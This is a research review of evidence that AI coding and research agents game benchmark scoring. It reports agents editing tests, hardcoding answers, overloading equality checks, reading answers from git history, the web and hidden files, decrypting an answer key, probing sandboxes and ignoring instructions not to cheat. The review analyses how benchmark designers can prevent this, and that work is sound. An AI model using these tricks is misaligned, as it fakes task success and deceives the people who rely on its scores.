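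No paper met every condition, and 114 failed the check on integrity. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, and 68 claimed work the agent had never done. The judge also flagged 23 for using held-out data during development, including at least one from every agent. The marking was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single item. GPT-6 Astra's papers satisfied 98% of the integrity items and 84% of the scientific ones, the best results of any agent, though the judge was also GPT-6 Astra and may have favoured them.

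Lee and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the honest agents in the shadow evaluations. All 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8, the model Kirgis and colleagues used, failed the integrity check. The two studies applied different standards, and Kirgis and colleagues had told their main agent to double-check its subagents' work. They also looked at only two papers, which may have been two of the better runs.

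A test stays useful for longer if it is kept confidential. Google DeepMind (2026) is working with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners to run a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in an environment designed to protect privacy. This should keep the questions out of the model's training data. The scores can still influence the next version of the model, so the partners will need new questions if they test the same developer often enough.

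## Does seeing the scoring make agents game it?

Keeping a test confidential stops an agent from preparing for it. People who would hide the scoring code as well often also worry that an agent may be more likely to game the score if it can see how a program scores its work. If they are right, showing an agent its criteria has a drawback even when the agent can't change them.

The worry goes back at least to June 2025, when *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by the AI-testing research group METR, compared OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, an early version of o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, it did so more than 43 times as often, which works out to at least 30% of runs, and on one of those problems it did so in every run.

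METR suggests that the difference may come from o3 being able to read the full scoring function on RE-Bench. This would make the function easier to bypass, and might also give the model the idea of doing so. In one of METR's examples, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Instead, its program searched the running scorer for the correct answer it had already computed, and returned that. The program also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish.

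METR gives two other possible explanations: the RE-Bench tasks are harder, and the software around the model was different. METR also looked for hacks differently on the two sets of tasks. On HCAST, another AI model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. On RE-Bench, people started with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacks, which turned up many more. This difference probably widened the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. When METR tried both the AI monitor and the high-score filter on the same runs of an older Claude model, the monitor caught four of the five hacks that either method found. A monitor that good would not miss nearly every hack on HCAST, though five cases is a tiny sample.

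Some agents also looked for answers nobody had shown them. On a task involving programming contests, o3 often assumed that the answers were in its environment and wrote code to read them, though there were none. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, and hiding the answers could hardly have prevented them.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied agents' access to the tests while keeping the tasks the same. They changed the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the description. For example, the description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a faulty test. Any program that passes the changed tests must have violated the description, so they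 could count cheats without a judge.

The test set has 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming-contest problems, each in two versions. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in one test, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. It could read the tests in both cases, but on the contest problems it had no tools and so couldn't edit them. Since the cheating rate changed this much with the task and tools while the tests stayed visible, METR's other explanations look much more plausible.

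Difficulty looks like a weaker explanation, because models cheated more on problems that were easier in their original form. But none of the altered problems had an honest solution, so we can learn little from this result about agents that game a solvable problem because it is too hard for them.

On the SWE-bench problems, Zhong and colleagues compared three kinds of access:

| Access to the tests | Cheating on the altered problems | Success on the original problems |
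|---|---|---|
| Read and change | 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3 (conflicting version) | High |
| Read only | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | About as high |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating on the conflicting problems by editing tests, so read-only access took away their main method. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Some of their programs checked for the exact input in the test and returned the output it required. Others counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second one. An agent can do both without changing the tests, as long as it can read them.

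The near-zero rate for hidden tests is almost guaranteed by the setup, because an agent can't return the wrong answer a test requires unless it knows what the test requires. Hiding the tests blocked this kind of cheating, but an agent equally inclined to cheat might have tried something the benchmark doesn't count. Zhong and colleagues think most of the few programs that still passed did so because they were written to handle unexpected inputs, not because the agent cheated.

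### What hiding the tests costs

The agents solved fewer of the original problems when they couldn't see the tests. Part of this loss is real, since running a test is a good way to find a bug. But part probably reflects the unfair tests OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, because an agent that can read such a test can fill in what the problem description left out.

Some of the agents' success with visible tests also came from cheating. Zhong and colleagues had AI monitors check solutions that had passed the original tests, then read some of the ones the monitors flagged. Most of those they read involved cheating, such as editing tests or writing in expected answers. So if a designer first made the descriptions complete, hiding the tests would probably reduce genuine success by less than the overall drop suggests.

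Feedback had a smaller effect. Across all the models, letting agents resubmit after learning which tests had failed raised success on the original problems from 80% to 83% and cheating on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. Whether feedback is worthwhile depends on how many tests are faulty. With 90 sound problems and 10 impossible ones, it would add about 2.7 solutions and 0.5 cases of cheating.

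*ImpossibleBench* describes a GPT-5 run that shows how repeated failure can lead an agent to cheat. The altered test required an error code to equal two different words at once. GPT-5 wrote a correct solution, noticed the contradiction, left the test alone as instructed, and scored zero. After five failed attempts with the correct solution, it passed by making the error code an object that counts as equal to any text. It had recognised the faulty test well before then, so seeing the test wasn't enough on its own to make it cheat.

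### Memorised verses

The loophole in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* was an accident. The experimenters, who work on an app that helps people memorise the Quran, wanted a program that could take a speech-recognition transcript, identify the verses recited, and divide the transcript between them. It also had to reject the four recordings out of 258 that weren't recitation. The score was the sum of the three kinds of error. A program that did nothing scored 2.0, and a perfect one would have scored about zero.

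Claude Code (on Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (on GPT-5.5) had three runs each, and each run ended after an hour or 30 experiments. The agents could edit their own program but not the scoring script. There was no held-out set, so programs were scored on the same recordings the agents were working on. Whenever a program got a recording wrong, the failure report printed the correct verse numbers, and the instructions didn't tell the agents not to copy them.

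All six runs arrived at the same basic method, which was to tidy the spelling, use short sequences of words to find the right chapter, and then align the transcript with the text. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with scores between 0.062 and 0.088. Codex was already somewhat better by its thirteenth experiment, at 0.026 to 0.044. It kept going and finished between 0.005 and 0.010, partly by writing answers into its code. For example, one of its programs contained an entry that matched a single garbled transcript to the correct verse.

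The experimenters could count these answers without a judge, because verse numbers in the data have six digits. Codex's three programs contained 39, 19 and 41 six-digit numbers. A few may have been legitimate, such as those marking where a chapter begins. Claude Code explicitly refused to add special cases for individual recordings, and its programs contained no six-digit numbers.

For the second study, the experimenters held out 107 recordings and removed the correct answers from the failure reports. They told both agents about the held-out set and warned them that memorising wouldn't help. Each agent again had three runs, and the experimenters isolated every run from the others.

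| Average over three runs (lower error is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study: error on the visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study: six-digit numbers in each program | 0 | 19 to 41 |
| Second study: error on the visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study: held-out error in finding and dividing verses | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Second study: full held-out error | 0.121 | 0.251 |

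Neither agent memorised answers this time. Codex's method for finding and dividing verses also did better on the held-out recordings, although the experimenters had expected it to transfer badly. Its full error was higher because one of its programs accepted a recording that wasn't recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so the mistake added 0.5 to that program's error.

The same mistake distorts the generalisation gap. On the full score, Codex's average gap was 0.231 and Claude Code's was 0.052, which makes Codex look far more overfitted. Without the mistaken acceptance, Codex's gap would have been about 0.065. Two of Codex's programs reduced the visible error to below 0.01 and the third stopped at 0.045, but all three were about equally good at finding and dividing verses in the held-out recordings. The extra tuning did no harm, but most of it seems to have been wasted.

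Three runs are too few to show that Codex is the better agent for this task. Claude Code's best program had a held-out error of 0.0796, almost the same as Codex's best at 0.0793. The first study is also too little evidence to conclude that Codex games scores and Claude Code doesn't. Gabor and colleagues saw explicit reward hacking by both agents, which ran older models and could edit the tests. If Claude models still prefer to cheat by editing tests, as they did in ImpossibleBench, the read-only scoring script would have prevented it here.

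### Which of the four changes mattered

The experimenters made all four changes at once and acknowledge that they can't credit any one of them. A held-out set can't influence an agent that doesn't know about it, so the new split probably mattered mainly through the announcement. Isolation also seems unlikely to have stopped Codex memorising answers, since those answers were in its own failure reports. The more likely explanations are the announcement and the removal of answers from the failure reports.

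The paper concludes that memorising disappeared "with one paragraph of disclosure", a stronger claim than its analysis supports. Removing the answers seems at least as likely a cause, because Codex's later experiments had relied on them. The experimenters say the most valuable follow-up would vary only whether the agents know about the held-out set.

The experimenters had isolated the runs because of what happened in early attempts at the second study. One Codex run used a shared Git history, the record of every saved version of a project, to read the first study's logs and an unfinished solution by Claude Code. Claude Code twice saved unrequested notes for "future runs on this repo" in its persistent memory, which lasts from one session to the next. No later run received the notes, but only because the experimenters never reused a folder. The instructions didn't forbid any of this.

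The experimenters threw out the affected attempts. Each new run started from a fresh copy with one saved version and no other branches, logs or test data.

The six runs in the first study shared one Git history, so a later run could have read an earlier one's work. The paper argues that this wouldn't explain the memorised answers, because Claude Code's program contained none to copy. But one Codex run could have copied another, in which case the three memorising runs were not independent observations.

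Cheating can also spread when agents see each other's work, according to *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). In one experiment, 720 agents worked alone on coding problems, some of which had faulty or contradictory tests. A quarter of the agents saw only the task, while the others also saw a cheat that worked. For some, the cheat had no named author. For others, it came from a teammate whose work had passed, and for the rest, it came from such a teammate and had also earned a better score.

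This experiment is better causal evidence than METR's comparison because the experimenters controlled what each agent saw. However, they showed the agents a working cheat, which is a much stronger hint than a scoring function.

### Visible labels and an impatient user

In AgentPressureBench, the benchmark from *Chasing the Public Score*, the agent's workspace always contained the correct labels for the public test, while those for the private test stayed hidden. A simulated user pressed the agent for up to 30 rounds to raise its public score.

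The researchers first tried this on a small task with census data. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did five runs each, and in all ten they reached 100% accuracy on the public test by exploiting its labels. Accuracy on the private test stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 usually started exploiting the labels in the first or second round, and Claude Opus 4.6 in the third or fourth.

The overall rate was 30% on the full benchmark (35% by the count in the paper's conclusion), but it varied widely between models. GPT models exploited the labels in 61.0% of runs and Claude models in 27.3%, while Llama 3.3 70B never did. When they exploited the labels, GPT models nearly always copied them straight into their answers, while Claude models more often trained on them.

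The researchers then varied how hard the user pushed, using three tasks and four agents, which gave 12 runs at each level:

| User's tone | Runs exploiting labels by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mild ("Nice improvement") | 25.0% | 19.7 |
| Firm | 58.3% | 8.2 |
| Insistent | 75.0% | 4.1 |
| Abusive | 41.7% | 12.2 |

The labels were equally visible throughout, so visibility can't explain these differences. The apparent improvement under abuse may be chance because there were so few runs. The agents' models ranked highest on the private test when the user was mild, so the extra pressure didn't produce better work.

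The researchers' instructions also affected how often agents exploited the labels. With an insistent user and no warning, agents exploited them in all 12 runs. They did so in nine runs when the researchers described the labels as part of a held-out test, and in one when the researchers banned using them. If agents in the Quran experiment responded similarly, the announcement of a held-out set would explain only part of the change. But the comparison is loose, because the agents in that experiment were trying to improve a program and had no user demanding a higher score every round.

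The agents could see the labels in every run, so the benchmark can't show how they would have behaved without them. Hiding the labels would have prevented the agents from copying them, and the agents might then have found other shortcuts or done better work.

### When a gap isn't gaming

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 complete pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the description required. The paper calls the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap".

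The clearest cheat came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results, and wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that matched each program to its saved result. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because its visible score was higher.

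Codex needed to see the test programs to build that table. But the run would still have ended with the real compiler if the search had chosen between candidates using tests Codex hadn't seen. Choosing candidates by visible score may be a wider problem, since Prasad and colleagues found that runs exploiting a shortcut had provisionally kept more changes that raised the visible score.

Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. In a more typical case, an agent built a database in which each kind of query worked alone but failed when combined with others. The database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the 65-point difference as reward hacking, but they also say the agent didn't game the tests deliberately, so the database would be better described as unfinished.

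Differences between models also fit the idea that SpecBench's gap mostly measures how well an agent can build large software. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench but generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench and AgentPressureBench. The effect of project size fits too, since the gap at the 90th percentile grew by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in code, although individual runs varied widely around that trend.

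Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents extra visible tests that combined several features, some about as hard as the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several others. More tests seem to help an agent that could do the work but didn't know it was incomplete. But the gap could also shrink because harder visible tests lower the visible score, so a designer would need the hidden scores to know whether the software got better.

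### An experiment that would separate the causes

An agent may not need to read the scoring code to game it if it learns from another source that nobody is checking. *Why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes such a case with DeepSeek v4 Pro. The model had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. A local script checked both requirements, but according to the project's notes, the automatic checks before release were temporarily skipping them. In one run, the model got the time down to 143 milliseconds with charts that were only a 7.7% match for the originals. It reasoned that the automatic checks wouldn't catch this and marked the work as ready.

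The model did this in only two of 77 runs. But the researchers could influence how often it gamed tasks by changing what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. An experiment on visibility therefore has to control what the agent knows about the scoring as well as which files it can open.

None of these studies varies the main permissions one at a time on the same tasks. Atinafu and Cohen's two switches come close, but they separate reading held-out data from changing the evaluation, and their agents ran on small, old models. A fuller experiment would vary four things:

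- whether the agent can read the scoring code and tests
- whether it can change them
- whether feedback names the items it got wrong, with the correct answers, or gives only a total
- whether the agent knows that a held-out test will follow

Write access without read access is rare in practice, so the experimenters could drop that combination. This leaves three kinds of access: hidden, read-only, and read and write. Testing each with both kinds of feedback, with and without the announcement, gives 12 conditions. Every condition should use the same model, instructions, tools and time limit.

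A clean copy of the scoring code outside the sandbox should produce the official score in every condition. The experimenters should count attempts to game the score as well as successes, because hiding the tests makes some cheats fail without making agents less likely to try them. They would also need ordinary tasks to measure honest success and impossible tasks to measure cheating.

With 50 runs in each condition, the experiment would need 600 in total. AgentPressureBench cost at least $14 a run, so the experiment would probably cost around $8,400, or more if the research tasks were longer. If agents gamed the score in about 30% of runs, comparing the 300 runs with the announcement to the 300 without it would reliably detect a difference of about eleven percentage points in that rate.

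The harm to honest work would be harder to measure. Suppose item-level feedback raised success from 80% to 83%, as resubmission did in ImpossibleBench. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,600 runs with the feedback and 2,600 without it, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compared results problem by problem.

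## Can hidden material stay hidden from an agent with tools?

We would learn little from the hidden-test conditions in such an experiment if the agents could find the tests. An agent with a shell can open any file it has permission to read, and an agent with web access may find the answers published online.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks for leaks of this kind. They call a run misleading if its score overstates what the agent can do. Usually, the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the scorer credited the result. An AI judge decided each case and had to cite evidence from the run's records. The table shows their five classes of exposure, with counts for 352 misleading runs and for AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks.

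| Exposure class | What gives away the answer or the score | Misleading runs | AutoLab tasks with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A public page, paper or well-known result | 303 | 4 |
| Hidden state | Withheld files or settings that the agent can read | 36 | 8 |
| Generation mechanism | A pattern left by the way someone produced the task | 7 | 1 |
| Interaction feedback | Scores or error messages | 0 | 0 |
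| Evaluation pipeline | A flaw in how the benchmark runs or scores the work | 6 | 11 |

The misleading runs come almost entirely from one benchmark, Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of scientific research problems. Frontier Science had 331 of them and all the other benchmarks together had about 100, so the total of 352 must be mostly Frontier Science. The zero for feedback doesn't show that scores are safe to hand out, since Anthropic's agents inferred labels from the scores they received.

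AutoLab is closer to the work of most research agents, and its problems were different. It had 24 tasks with a shortcut available. In 19 of them, the agent could read hidden material or the scoring had a flaw, and the benchmark's designers could fix both. These counts include tasks that some agents solved properly without using the shortcut.

### Answers left in the workspace

Designers sometimes withhold an answer key but leave a copy in the agent's workspace. In one AutoLab task, the agent must produce a very small neural network that can judge positions in a board game. The setup program puts the held-out positions and their labels in the workspace. Shao and colleagues found no evidence that the agent had used them. On a problem from SWE-bench Pro, however, an agent found the corrected code and the hidden tests in its workspace and submitted the official fix.

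A project's version history is a common source of such leaks. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks give the agent the code from before a repair, but the history still contains the later versions unless the designers remove them.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how a model that the AI company Poolside was training learned to find the fixes for SWE-bench Pro tasks in the code's version history. Over one weekend, the model gained 20% on the benchmark and reached about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not made a similar jump. Poolside then found the same weakness in several other benchmarks. One had removed the other branches but kept the tags for later releases, which can lead to the same code.

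This leak is easy to fix once somebody notices it. Poolside deleted everything outside the current line of development, and SWE-bench's maintainers have removed later versions from the files they distribute. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a more thorough method that Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The company replaces the whole history with a single saved version before the agent starts, and restores the original only for scoring.

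Careful evaluators miss such things too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string. CAISI discovered that agents had found one of these strings in a configuration file included by accident. A separate container like AIRA2's removes the need to find and delete every copy.

### Answers on the web

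After Poolside trimmed the history, its agents looked for the fixes on GitHub, the site that hosts many of the original projects. When Poolside blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and the package registries that programmers install software from. Not all of these attempts worked.

Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without showing it which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's history. Among the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Cursor then sealed the history and blocked web access except to package registries, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

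Composer 2.5's score fell further than Claude's, from 74.7% to 54.0%, even though Cursor sells Composer and had a reason to make Claude, a competing model, look bad. But Cursor also has its own benchmark, built from private code, so it gains from doubts about public benchmarks whichever model does worse.

The 63% amounts to about 55 of the original 87 points, but sealing lowered the score by only 14. If sealing affected only the problems whose fixes the agent had looked up, the agent could solve about three-quarters of those without looking. It may have remembered some fixes from its training, which no sandbox can prevent. Some of the 14-point drop may also come from losing access to useful documentation.

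On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Cursor compared more models. The table shows the highest effort setting it tested for each.

| Model | Usual set-up | Sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

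Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the score rose by nearly 15 points in the usual set-up but by only six in the sealed one, where the agent couldn't look up the answers. About 60% of the apparent progress therefore disappeared in the sealed set-up. The size of the gap also depends on the instructions, because agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

CAISI had seen far less of this in 2025. In its SWE-bench Verified logs, which cover about 500 problems per model, it found only two cases, both involving o3, where an agent solved a problem by reading a newer version of the code. The benchmarks and detection methods differ, but the increase is consistent with Cursor's comparison of successive Claude models.

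Retrieval was even more common on Frontier Science. Two models passed 494 of 960 attempts, and Shao and colleagues' AI judge classed 67% of the passing runs as misleading. In most of these, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The rate was similar for GPT-5.5 (65.0%) and Kimi K2.6 (69.7%), which suggests that the problem lies more with the benchmark than with either model. The true rate may be higher, because the judge caught only 29 of 38 cases of copying in a hand-labelled sample, though it also wrongly flagged two of 12 honest runs.

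Runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, compared with 0.403 for the others. Shao and colleagues treat the difference as score inflation, but the agents that found the paper may also have been more persistent, which could explain some of the gap.

Exposure can be widespread without changing the overall score much. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web to answer medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, the main agent found pages containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. On the harder MedXpertQA, it did so for under 1%.

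The agent answered correctly about 98% of the time when it found a MedMCQA answer this way, and 84% of the time when its search turned up only benchmark-related sites without the question or answer. If the two groups of questions are equally hard, a 13-point gain on a quarter of the questions would add about three points to the overall score. Wang and colleagues report a maximum inflation of 4% across their six benchmarks.

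### What it costs to block the web

Blocking the web stops most of this, but Poolside found that the sites with the answers also have legitimate uses. Its software needed GitHub to set up the agents and to install packages for scoring. Agents also had good reasons to use GitHub, such as reading the source code of a library the project depended on. One task in Terminal-Bench requires the agent to download a video from YouTube.

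It can also be hard to say which searches are cheating. In another Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to reproduce a program that renders images by tracing light. The agent found a small renderer on a programmer's website, which helped but wasn't a copy of the answer. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is a normal engineering skill. They conclude that changing the benchmark can't prevent retrieval as long as the agent has network access.

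CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) recommends deciding case by case how much internet access to allow. CAISI found that its agents used the internet mostly to install packages, so it now runs coding tests fully offline. For hacking challenges, where agents also consulted documentation and a database of factored numbers, it lets them install packages and visit a list of approved sites.

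Even package registries can leak answers. CAISI found that o3 had installed a later release of a library and read the bug fix in it. Cursor's sealed set-up, which Cursor calls a best-effort control, still allows access to registries. A private copy of the registry with only the releases from before the fix would prevent this leak.

Blocking access hinders a research agent more than an agent that fixes bugs, because research depends on knowing what others have done. Designers could provide a fixed collection of papers from before the result appeared, though the choice of papers might itself hint at the result.

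Using unpublished problems avoids much of the difficulty. Shao and colleagues, several of whom work at Tencent, examined 681 runs on four of the company's internal test suites and found none that were misleading. An agent also can't look up the answer to a question that nobody has answered, although the data used to score its work may still be public.

### Clues in the task itself

An agent with web access may recognize that a question comes from a benchmark and search for the answer key. BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, so blocking web access would defeat its purpose. BrowseComp encrypts its published answers, but the password is in public code.

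The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes Anthropic's investigation of how the model got the answers to two test questions. After hundreds of failed searches, the model inferred from the oddly specific wording that it was probably being tested. It then identified the test and decrypted the answers. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed. Anthropic doesn't classify this as a safety failure, because nobody had restricted the model's searches.

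According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an improved detection system flagged 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The larger concern is that protecting the key against accidental discovery, as the designers had done, was no longer enough.

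The workspace can provide similar clues. Cursor describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019. The copy of the program in its workspace was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug, so it started looking for the fix.

Some tasks reveal the answer directly. One task in MLS-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, is to write a method that infers from data which variables cause which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. In another task, an agent had to learn by trial and error which choices gave the highest rewards. A visible setting made the supposedly random rewards predictable, and using it raised the score from about 0.4 to a perfect 1.0.

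Shao and colleagues constructed these two cases to test their judge, so they don't show how often agents find such patterns. The judge found no misleading runs among 139 ordinary ones on a smaller version of MLS-Bench. But these patterns are probably the hardest leaks to notice, because the code opens no private file and assuming an order among the variables can be a reasonable scientific choice.

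Withholding the answer key doesn't help here, because the pattern is in the data the agent needs to do its work. Shao and colleagues recommend removing the pattern, for example by shuffling the variables or drawing random settings that the agent can't see. Rerunning a finished method on shuffled data would also show whether it had depended on the variables' order.

### Weak separation between agent and scorer

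An agent doesn't need the answers if it can influence how a program marks its work, and sometimes it gets a high mark without trying to influence the marking. In one run on WildClawBench, which tests agents on everyday jobs, the agent read a book chapter it was supposed to summarise and then stopped. The benchmark's check classed the empty submission as invalid, but the scorer gave it full marks.

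Other flaws come from trusting the agent's code to behave normally while the scorer measures it. Several AutoLab tasks time a program over repeated runs on the same input. A program could save its answer from one run and return it almost instantly in later runs, which would make the measured speed meaningless. On the sorting task, the agent wrote a real sorting program anyway. Giving each timed run a new, secret input would make saved answers useless.

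Researchers at Berkeley built an AI system to attack benchmarks and test how far it could exploit such flaws. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports the first results. Without solving any tasks, the system scored at or near 100% on six of the eight benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last.

The team's later paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers ten benchmarks. Their system, BenchJack, found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. One of the nine was MLE-bench, and several of the studies of research agents used its contests. The audit tested MLE-bench's own scoring setup, so it doesn't directly cast doubt on AIRA2, which used a different one.

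BenchJack could use only the information and actions available to an agent in a normal run, but its task was to find flaws rather than to solve the problem. Its scores therefore measure how much cheating a benchmark would allow, not how much ordinary agents cheat.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Flaws caused by poor separation between agent and scorer were less common than some other kinds, but just one could compromise the whole benchmark. SWE-bench, for instance, based its scores on test results produced in an environment that the agent's submission could alter. It resets the known test files, but this didn't remove the weakness.

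The Berkeley team then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all of the original attacks, but BenchJack soon found new ones, and vulnerability fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four already had better separation or stricter handling of the agent's output. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were still open to attack. On two of the four benchmarks, BenchJack could no longer find a working attack, though a different attacker might.

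On the other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, repairing individual flaws helped much less. Wang and colleagues argue that these benchmarks need a new boundary between agent and scorer, which is hard to add later. Anyone planning to run a research agent for days would do better to build a separate scorer first.

Agents may put more effort into understanding a scorer than into finding answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an August report from METR and Redwood Research, concludes that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked.

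CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks in 2025, but attempts were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench challenge, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, agents from five models edited the tests, but the edits had no effect because the scorer restored the original tests before marking.

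CAISI therefore recommends reading the records of runs even when the known loopholes are closed. It uses several AI reviewers, gives them the intended solution so they can spot when an agent used a different one, and has people check the cases they flag. It began with reviewers that flagged too many cases, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a case the reviewers missed.

It also asks benchmark designers to state whether agents should have internet access. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with access, and learned only from other evaluators' published records that they ran it without. Such records also helped when users discovered the leak in the version history. SWE-bench keeps the logs of leaderboard submissions, so people could check which earlier results the leak had affected.

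## Can instructions do the work of concealment?

Sealing every leak is a lot of work and takes away tools that an honest agent could use. A designer could instead leave the agent access to the answers and the web and tell it not to use them. If agents always obeyed, there would be little reason to hide anything.

### Three prompts for 22 models

The security company Dreadnode tested this by giving 22 models the same 23 Cybench challenges, for which people have published solutions online (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). Each agent had a shell, web search and up to 30 minutes per challenge.

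The researchers tested the agents with three different prompts. The first didn't mention cheating. In the standard prompt, they told agents to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching the web for the solution or reading the secret string from files. In the severe prompt, they listed the forbidden actions, said they were monitoring the evaluation, and threatened automatic failure.

Each model tried each challenge once under each prompt, for a total of 1,518 runs. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked every run, and people reviewed the cases still in dispute. The researchers left out 23 Grok 4.20 runs, in most of which the model stopped without trying.

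| | No mention of cheating | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Runs passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Runs with cheating through the web | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs that probed the sandbox for answers | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The rise in honest passes partly reflects how passes are counted, because a model that looks up a solution is counted as cheating even if it could have found the solution itself. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges under the first prompt, cheating on 11 of them. Under the standard prompt it passed 20 without cheating, so it had apparently been looking up answers it didn't need.

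The prompts worked much better against web searches than against probing, such as looking through the sandbox for the secret string or the scoring files. Seven models that never probed under the first prompt did so under the severe one. The totals are too small to show that the severe prompt made agents more likely to probe, but it didn't stop them. In seven runs under the severe prompt, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

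Kouremetis (2026), in a shorter version of *Every Model Cheats*, says the prompts increased cheating in four models. The full paper treats these increases as noise, because two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges out of 23 by chance. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on 7 challenges under the first prompt, 16 under the standard one and none under the severe one. Even that increase was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

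Some models obeyed much more consistently than others. Fourteen had no cheated passes under the severe prompt, while Grok 4.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 together accounted for 16 of the 43 runs where an agent still tried to cheat.

### General warnings and named files

A year earlier, instructions had hardly worked at all. In 2025 METR gave o3 a task that involved speeding up a training script, and tried adding four different requests to the instructions. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often the model's first response included a plan to reward-hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

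| Added to the instructions | Runs with a plan to reward-hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward-hack | 70% |
| A claim that researchers would use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per wording, the differences could easily be chance. Of the 80 runs with an added request, 63 (79%) included such a plan, almost the same share as with no request.

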